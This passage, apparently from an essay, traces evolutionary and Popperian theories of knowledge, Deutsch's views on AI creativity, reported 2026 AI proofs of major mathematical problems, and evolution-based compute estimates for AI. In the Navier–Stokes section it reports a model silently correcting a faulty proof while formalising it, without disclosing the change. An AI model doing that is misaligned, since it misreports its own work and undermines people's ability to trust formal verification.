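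The population does not make the whole network innate. An animal with five switches needs 32 tries on average and is already 97% as fit as one that has everything right from birth, so there is little selection pressure to replace the last switches. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found something similar when they evolved networks to recognise patterns. A moderate amount of learning sped up evolution the most, but too much slowed it, presumably because even networks with poor genes then did well.

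The model also assumes that the animal recognises the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to evolve before learning can guide evolution. They also concede that the effect matters little where the landscape already slopes gently uphill, and nobody knows how much of a real landscape is like that.

### Campbell and Popper: trials that cost less than a life

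The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all knowledge grows by trial and error of this sort. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he claimed that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping and reproducing the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that a variation is no more likely to occur when it would be right than when it would be wrong, and that the direction of the last error does not guide the next attempt. Some variations can still be more likely than others.

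People do not seem to search blindly. A forager who wants water looks for a line of green trees instead of walking at random. Campbell replied that such shortcuts are knowledge produced by an earlier blind search, and that each one still works by running a blind search, but one that takes less effort. For example, a ship's radar sends out pulses in every direction without any information about where the rocks are. The pulses that hit rocks bounce back and show the ship what to avoid.

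In *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974), Campbell arranged these substitutes in a hierarchy of ten levels. At the lowest level, a single-celled animal swims until it happens on food. Higher levels include senses that let an animal explore at a distance, habits and instincts, and thought, in which an animal tries out actions on a remembered scene. Imitation lets one animal profit from another's trials. Language, accumulated culture and science come last. The levels are nested because each one supplies the standard by which a faster process selects. An animal that prefers sweet food can choose between two fruits in seconds, using a preference that took selection many generations to produce. The preference can also mislead the animal, because artificial sweeteners taste sweet but supply little or no energy.

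The philosopher Karl Popper described the growth of science in nearly the same way. In the lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks* (1965) he used the scheme

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂,

in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, criticism eliminates errors, and a new problem appears. He thought that the amoeba and Einstein both follow it. But the amoeba is part of its own theory and may die of a mistake, whereas Einstein can write his theory down and look for its faults. In Popper's phrase, people can let their theories die in their stead.

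The forager's memory variant needs about 2,000 generations to replace its rivals, but a forager who believes a certain mushroom is safe can give up that belief in a minute if someone else remembers who fell ill from eating it last year.

### Is the variation really blind?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton became the main defender of Campbell's theory. He found that the proportion of successful works a scientist or composer produces stays about the same throughout a career. He argued that it should rise if experience taught people to foresee which ideas would work. In 2007 he also reported that Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* move away from the final version and back rather than approaching it steadily. Robert Weisberg, another psychologist, had studied the same sketches and concluded that Picasso had the overall plan from the beginning and worked within it.

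Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that creative people use what they know to guide their search for ideas. Research on chess supports him. Adriaan de Groot found that the best players consider better moves than weaker players do, but not many more of them. A constant success rate is at most weak evidence against Sternberg's view, since experts may take on harder problems as they improve.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner made a more precise objection in *Darwinian "Blind" Hypothesis Formation Revisited* (2010). In biology, the causes of a mutation are unrelated to the causes that later favour or remove it, whereas in thought, the same understanding of the problem affects which ideas occur to someone and which ones they keep. She accepts that thinkers cannot fully foresee which ideas will work, but this does not mean they generate ideas blindly in the biological sense.

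Simonton later treated blindness as a matter of degree. He scored each idea by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it is, and how much of that usefulness the thinker already knew. A routine solution scores close to 1, and an idea that unexpectedly turns out well scores close to 0.

Campbell's supporters can still say that any foresight an expert has came from earlier trial and error, whether by the expert, teachers or ancestors. This may well be true, but it is very hard to test, because a supporter can credit any foresight to some earlier search. It also concerns where the knowledge came from, while Sternberg and Kronfeldner were discussing how the thinker uses it now.

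The 20 connections show how much that difference can matter. An engineer who knows the right setting for 15 of them has only 32 combinations left to try, instead of about a million. The engineer may have learned those 15 settings from earlier searches, but the present search is still 32,768 times shorter. The engineer still has to guess the last five, because knowing which guess was right would mean already having the answer. Both sides can accept this description. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how far people's knowledge narrows the search in a given field, which is an empirical question. Someone designing a search needs to know the answer to that more than whether to call the search Darwinian.

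### What explanations can do that genes cannot

Deutsch adopts Popper's account of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that genes and human ideas both contain knowledge that arises by variation and selection, but that only people create explanations.

In biological evolution, every intermediate form must survive and reproduce. Deutsch argues that thought is free of this constraint, because people can work for years on a theory that is plainly wrong in its present form, as long as it still interests somebody.

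People can also reject an explanation without trying it out. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. The myth's details are easy to change, because another goddess or another bargain would explain winter just as well. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Changing any part of that would spoil the explanation. Deutsch thinks an explanation is good if it is hard to change in this way.

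Besides Greek winters, the tilted axis explains why Australia has summer while Greece has winter, and it implies that other planets with tilted axes have seasons. Deutsch uses the term "reach" for this power to solve problems beyond the original one. He thinks the knowledge in genes rarely has much reach. A polar bear's genes contain the knowledge of how to keep a bear warm in the Arctic, whereas people who understand heat can keep warm in the Arctic or on the Moon.

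The contrast between genetic and human knowledge is not sharp, because genetic knowledge can also apply to new situations. In the podcaster Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that a wolf chasing a rabbit can run through a pattern of trees it has never seen because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge. That knowledge works in any forest a wolf might enter. He also notes in his book that the genetic code evolved in simple cells and later proved able to specify elephants. He says the wolf is not creative, since the same inherited program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. Telling a scary story by a campfire takes a less sophisticated program than the chase, he says, but no animal can do it.

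### Does universality leave room for a higher kind of mind?

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. If that is right, no mind can be as far above people as people are above ants. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can, limited only by speed and memory. He adds that people can remove those limits with more hardware, since whatever technology makes an artificial mind fast is available to human thinkers too.

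The first step is a well-established result about computation, but it does not by itself establish anything about understanding. A clerk could work through a program with pencil and paper, one instruction at a time, and get the right output without knowing what it meant. Deutsch needs the further claim that human thought, and not only the machinery it runs on, is universal. He argues that declaring part of the world permanently beyond explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural. This is a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but it does not prove that people will be able to grasp them all.

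Even if they can, the second step largely leaves out speed, because Deutsch's argument is about what a mind can eventually explain. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Given enough time, the slower mind could reach the same explanations, but it would always finish later in a competition to design a drug or a weapon. Patel objects in the interview that nobody can easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain. A person who consults a fast computer still thinks about its answers at the speed of nerve cells.

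Deutsch also applies the argument to differences between people. Except in cases of brain damage, he attributes nearly all of them to ideas and interests instead of hardware. Patel replies that identical twins raised in different families have very similar test scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that the cause might be some trait, which he does not identify, that leads adoptive parents to treat both twins alike. That is possible, but universality does not require this explanation, because two people could be able to understand all the same things and still need very different amounts of time.

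### Know-how that nobody understood

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson explain human success differently. In books such as *Not by Genes Alone* (Richerson and Boyd, 2005) and *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015), they argue that much of what people know how to do accumulated without anyone understanding why it worked. People copy those who are successful or respected, or do what most others do. Small accidental improvements survive because the people who use them prosper and attract imitators.

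Henrich's best example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. The remaining poison does its damage over years, so a cook who dropped the tedious steps would see no harm. Cooks stay safe by copying the whole procedure on trust. After the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, some of the people who adopted it had no such tradition, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there.

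Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). Volunteers moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each had five attempts, then passed on their last two arrangements to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later volunteers understood the physics no better than earlier ones. Letting volunteers also pass on written theories did not help much, because the theories were usually incomplete and discouraged people from trying anything else.

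Henrich also offered a model of how much a population can keep. Suppose N learners all imitate the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the model by an amount α, and the results scatter by an amount β. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

In a large group, a few lucky learners surpass the person they copy, and the next generation copies them. If α is seven times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 620 people. Henrich used this to explain why the people of Tasmania, cut off by rising seas, seem to have lost some of their technology. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the explanation in 2016 and found little archaeological support for a general link between population size and complex tools.

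Deutsch counters that nobody can copy a skill just by watching, because every action has endless features and the learner has to guess which ones matter. He therefore thinks that passing on complex culture already took creativity, and that creativity first evolved for this purpose. Some evidence goes against him. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box with a series of actions, some of them useless. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, but the children went on copying them. Children evidently do not need to know what an action is for to copy it, although they must still pick it out from the demonstrator's other movements.

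The manioc recipe supports Deutsch's view that know-how without explanation has little reach. A cook who knows only the recipe cannot work out how to treat a different poisonous root, as someone who knew about cyanide could. Such know-how also grew slowly, over many lifetimes, though still far faster than it could have through genetic evolution. But the recipe counts against any stronger claim that valuable and complicated knowledge requires explanation, because people built up a large body of it without one.

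### Deutsch's conclusion for AI

Deutsch thinks that an artificial general intelligence, a program with the full range of human thought, is certainly possible, because a universal computer can run whatever program the brain runs, but that nobody knows how to write it. In the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that researchers cannot specify creativity as a list of behaviours, since the point of a creative program is to produce ideas its makers did not have. In his view, they first need a theory of how minds create explanations, and finding one is a philosophical problem. He wrote that expecting general intelligence to emerge without such a theory is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, states that progress in AI is not progress towards general intelligence.

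Deutsch is also unimpressed by the use of evolutionary algorithms to improve a program's behaviour. When such an algorithm produces a walking robot, the programmer has already chosen the robot's parts, the form of its programs and how its performance is scored. Deutsch suspects that much of the knowledge in the result came from those choices.

Natural selection produced creative people without a theory of creativity, so such a theory cannot be strictly necessary. Deutsch therefore has to argue that an uninformed search is unlikely to succeed again. He can point out that selection seems to have produced creativity only once, after billions of years. A separate argument, which goes back to Alan Turing, concerns whether engineers should expect to do better.

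### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Since September 2026, new material has been available for testing Deutsch's claim, most of it from an unreleased model at OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. Much of it depends on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof that passes in Lean establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement expresses the intended claim.

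On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", and OpenAI concludes that it can. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, and that the same computing would have cost a customer about $15 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents took part. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents needed about 88 hours and that translating the proof into Lean took another 17.

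The agents had earlier work to build on. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had worked on the problem with the help of AI for almost a year, and had a breakthrough in August. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Mathematicians generally believe that the theorem is correct, but there is less support for the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the Lean code and found that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code requires five and is therefore weaker. They conclude that the code does not verify the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also show how such a mismatch can arise. When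 they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty proof about a cubic equation, the model fixed the error without saying so and returned a correct proof.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which came from about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much computing as three hours of the company's best public chatbot service. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The mathematician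 Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to prove right or repairable, and some to contain serious errors. Experts have not yet checked most of the results.

Three further claims followed on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* lists a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Even if the disproof stands, it would not overturn the assumption behind Kaznatcheev's second result on fitness landscapes, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to be feasible.

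The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI says that its model proved that the theory exists in the mathematician's sense, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the statement in the Lean code matches the problem, and they published the code, which is about a million lines long. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released. The committee members do not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI chose them. At ten seconds a line, one person would need nearly 2,800 hours just to read the code, which illustrates how much a difference in speed can matter between minds of supposedly equal range.

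A similar case involves Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists have certified the proof. The newspaper's later article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, found nobody outside the team who had reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

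### Two readings of the results

One reading is that Deutsch was wrong to think that a creative machine requires a theory of creativity. OpenAI has not claimed to have such a theory, yet its model settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Nobody could find a 166-page argument by trying symbols at random. The agents had to invent intermediate results, see which ones would help and abandon others, much as Popper describes. The process also fits Campbell's account, because a language model draws on plenty of knowledge to propose many arguments, often flawed ones, and a strict checker keeps those that hold.

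On the other reading, the results are what we would expect from Deutsch's distinction. People had chosen the famous problems and stated them exactly, and Lean could check with certainty whether an answer was correct, much as Hinton and Nowlan's animals recognise the good network. The output established that something was true without making clear why. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a harder standard that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in June, before any of these results. He asked whether a model could discover relativity given only the evidence Einstein had, and thought current models probably could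 not.

The strongest form of the second reading has become harder to defend. A proof that people find unreadable may still contain new ideas, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University expects this one to help his field after serious rewriting. People also may not have posed all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

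But the results come from the one field where a machine can check an answer completely, and they do not show that the same methods would produce a good explanation in biology or economics, where nothing like Lean exists. Even within mathematics, Deutsch's idea of reach suggests a better test than whether a proof is correct. In November 2026, mathematicians were still trying to read the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs. If they find that the constructions in those proofs solve problems nobody gave the model, it will be difficult to deny that the model created explanatory knowledge.

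## If evolution managed it, can engineers? The argument from Turing to compute estimates

Deutsch thinks nobody can build a creative machine without a theory of creativity. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had more faith in trial and error, provided an intelligent person ran the trials. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time, so an experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another.

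Turing compared this work to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to genes and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". The forager's memory variant, for example, needs about 2,000 generations to replace its rivals, whereas an experimenter could give two machines the same memory test and know within a day which was better. Experimenters also don't have to wait for random mutations. Turing wrote that if they can trace the cause of a weakness, they can probably think of a change that would correct it.

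### The argument in numbered steps

Later writers turned Turing's comparison into an argument that human-level AI is within reach. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it in 1976 by analogy with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly long before people built aeroplanes. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe his reasoning, it has roughly this form:

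1. Evolution produced intelligence, several times, under tight constraints.
2. Engineers already do far better than evolution in some areas and will probably overtake it in the others.
3. So engineers will probably produce intelligence too, before very long.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a shorter version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
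2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. His "defeaters" included disasters and decisions not to build it. He defended the second premise by arguing that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same job much faster. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right software. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at more than half.

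The second premise cannot rest on a general rule that engineers can build whatever evolution has produced, because evolution produced the mosquito, which finds its own fuel and copies itself, and no engineer can build one. Other comparisons favour engineers just as strongly. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for people. Deciding whether intelligence is more like a mosquito or more like supersonic flight requires evidence about engineering, which the evolutionary argument does not supply.

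Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to fill this gap. One is a general judgement that a problem blind evolution could solve cannot be extremely difficult for engineers. The other is a specific plan to run an evolutionary algorithm on computers fast enough to repeat what evolution did. Both depend on the premise that producing human intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

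Evolution produced human intelligence on the only planet where anyone has been able to look, but that does not by itself establish this premise. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that it succeeds on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, because the conditions for making the observation determine what the observer will see.

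People would exist to study the matter even if bats hadn't evolved sonar. Finding sonar on Earth is therefore good evidence that it is not absurdly hard to evolve, while finding human intelligence here is much weaker evidence that the same is true of human intelligence.

How much weaker depends on a dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

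Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Waking up is no evidence about the coin, since somebody wakes up in every room either way. If you then learn you are in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a number that low after heads and only 1% do after tails.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours whichever possibility contains more people in your position. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you see the number on the door. Seeing a 7 cancels that advantage and leaves the odds even.

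The two rules give very different results for the evolution of intelligence. Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved intelligence favors neither the easy nor the hard possibility, because every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, the easy possibility would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so it becomes more likely by the same factor. Facts such as the late arrival of humans and the absence of visible aliens moderate this result, but the probability of extreme difficulty remains negligible.

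Self-indication therefore supports the evolutionary argument, but it also has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists had evidence favouring the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in the rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is easy. The rule also requires certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as there was any chance of it to begin with. A rule that answers biological questions almost regardless of the biological evidence is a weak basis for a forecast about engineering. Under self-sampling, the history of life can still provide some evidence.

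### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom look for clever animals outside the human line of descent, because humans would have existed even without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

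Suppose one theory holds that such animals evolve on every planet that has people, and another that they evolve on only 1% of those planets. Finding them on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory relative to the second by 100. This is good evidence that evolution can get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's abilities without extraordinary luck.

The evolution of intelligence in several lineages does not rule out exceptional luck. The shared ancestor already had nerve cells, which may have been very hard to evolve or may have had some rare feature that made large brains possible later. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The intelligence of crows, elephants and humans may also depend partly on the same accident, the extinction of the large dinosaurs, after which both birds and mammals diversified.

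Evolution may also have needed luck to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human-level thought, just as nobody could extend the chess programs of the 1990s into general reasoners. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as Homo sapiens probably did when they spread into the territory of other human species.

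### How many lucky steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter inferred from the date of human evolution that intelligence is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) recounts his 1983 argument. Humans appeared after about 5 billion years on a planet whose sun would last about 10 billion, and Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. If it were much longer, intelligence would evolve in time on very few planets, and only by luck. Carter preferred the second explanation.

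He attributed the difficulty to a small number of "hard steps". A step is hard, in the words of his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening in any year once the previous one is complete. The chance that one step has happened by time t is then roughly proportional to t, and the chance that n steps have all happened in sequence is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their habitable time T runs out, the share that had succeeded by time t is therefore

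(t/T)ⁿ.

The economist Robin Hanson used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the number of hard steps. If the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, humans appeared after 80% of the available time. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have succeeded this early. With 100 steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. Evolution could therefore have relied on luck to pass a handful of barriers, but not to improve the brain at hundreds of separate points.

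We can infer much less from the dates about how hard any one step was. Hanson imagined burglars who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most burglars fail, but those who succeed spend about the same time on each of the three, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Similarly, a step that normally takes a trillion years would look like one that normally takes ten billion.

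Even so, the model helps estimate when the improbable steps happened. If seven hard steps were scattered over 4.4 billion years and the last one produced humans, the chance that another fell within the six million years since the split from chimpanzees is less than 1%. Some of the other steps may also be irrelevant to a programmer, such as the origin of life and the invention of photosynthesis, which may have been extremely improbable but which a computer doesn't need. A hard step in the recent evolution of the brain would matter a great deal, though, and the dates cannot rule one out.

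In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question whether any hard steps exist. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which is roughly what Carter's model predicts. But Mills and colleagues argue that the same dates could have another cause. Each event may have had to wait for the environment to become suitable. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the Earth took billions of years to accumulate enough of it. If so, humans evolved late because the conditions they needed took a long time to develop. An event that seems to have happened only once may also have happened in other lineages that later died out.

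They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. If they are right, Carter's reason for thinking intelligence is rare disappears, because a short typical time no longer implies an early arrival. This would help the evolutionary argument for AI, since engineers do not have to wait for the atmosphere to change. It would not show that a human-level brain evolves easily once there is enough oxygen.

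### What it would cost to rerun evolution

If evolving intelligence was not exceptionally hard, engineers could try to repeat the process in a computer by brute force, and several writers have estimated how much computation that would take. They usually multiply the number of animals alive at a typical moment by the computation each animal's nervous system performs per second and by the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.

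Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate while working at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, and evolution was the largest. The forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes her derivation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). It has four steps:

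1. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago. At 32 million seconds a year, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶.
2. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra takes 10²¹ as the typical number of animals.
3. A nematode's nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second, so all of them together perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵.
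4. Over the whole period, the total is 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ operations.

The worms account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would together perform 7 × 10²⁴ per second, nearly as many as the worms, but for most of human history there were at most a few million people.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted insects instead. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by 100,000 nerve cells each and added a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ nerve cells. A simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating all of them would take 10²⁸, or 1,000 times Cotra's figure. Her figure is lower because her worms, with about 300 nerve cells each, have a thirtieth as many cells in total, and because she allows about a thirtieth as many operations for each cell.

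To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year. The lower end seems too low, because even one operation per second for each nerve cell, the least their assumptions allow, would require 10³⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that another century of hardware progress would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution.

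Shulman and Bostrom also thought that a sensible programmer could do the job with far less computation. Much of evolution's selection was for immune systems and other traits unrelated to thought, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. A programmer could select for intelligence alone and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty. They could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so there is no usable estimate of how much the plan would require.

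### Fourteen orders of magnitude

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The next table compares it with the middle estimates for Cotra's anchors. The "neural network" rows assume a model about as powerful as a human brain, trained on tasks that give feedback after seconds, hours or a year.

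| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁷ | 2 |
| Neural network, feedback after seconds | 10³¹ | 20,000 |
| Information in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million |
| Neural network, feedback after hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million |
| Neural network, feedback after a year | 10³⁸ | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |

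A gap of 14 orders of magnitude rules out a literal rerun of evolution for the foreseeable future. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take about 10²⁹ joules, or more than 100 million years of the world's present energy consumption. Companies often keep secret how much computation their models used, so newer models may have used more than Grok 4, but even a thousandfold increase would leave a gap of 11 orders of magnitude.

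The gap does not measure how far AI is from human intelligence. Models trained with around a hundred-trillionth of the anchor's compute already write working software, and OpenAI's unreleased model has settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. This is partly because gradient descent extracts far more information from each trial than natural selection does. It is also because a language model learns from text by people whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. The model gets much of what that history produced without repeating the computation.

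This supports Turing's expectation that engineers can avoid using most of the time and resources that evolution needed. It less clearly supports Moravec and Chalmers, who argue from what evolution produced without any prior intelligence, because nobody has built a comparable machine without using the products of human minds.

### The anchor as a forecast

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarises her overall 2020 forecast as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an even chance by about 2050. Some readers gave evolution more weight because they treated it as an upper limit on the computing power needed. They reasoned that if computers ever became powerful enough to rerun evolution, someone could produce human-level intelligence even without a better idea.

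Sempere had found that reasoning persuasive, but objected that 10⁴¹ was too low to be an upper limit. A simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run away from, and Cotra's total covers only the nerve cells. He estimated that running the computer game Minecraft takes about 500 billion operations per second, 50 million times what Cotra allows for a worm. If every worm needed its own world of that kind, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸. If a million worms shared each world, it would be 5 × 10⁴², still 50 times the anchor. A physically accurate Earth would take vastly more computation, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature so closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence. Cotra generally expected the environment to need much less computation than the AI being trained in it.

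The selection effect is a more serious objection to the upper limit, which is derived from one successful planet and holds only if that planet was typical. If only one planet in a million with animals produces human-level intelligence, a programmer should expect to simulate a million planets, and the limit rises to 10⁴⁷.

Others thought the anchor far too high. Yudkowsky distrusted the whole method. Still, according to *Bio Anchors*, he guessed that the right figure lay between the figures for evolution and a human childhood, and that new methods would move AI towards the childhood end. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, defended the lifetime anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He argued that the brain uses a different kind of learning algorithm from a deep neural network, so there is no reason to expect a machine built on the brain's algorithm to need as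 much training as Cotra's neural networks.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from more computation, and close on how fast spending would grow and chips would improve. Her main mistake was to expect better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the figure was nearer 3. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. With the newer figures, a later version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043 for human-level AI. This new forecast assumes that these growth rates continue.

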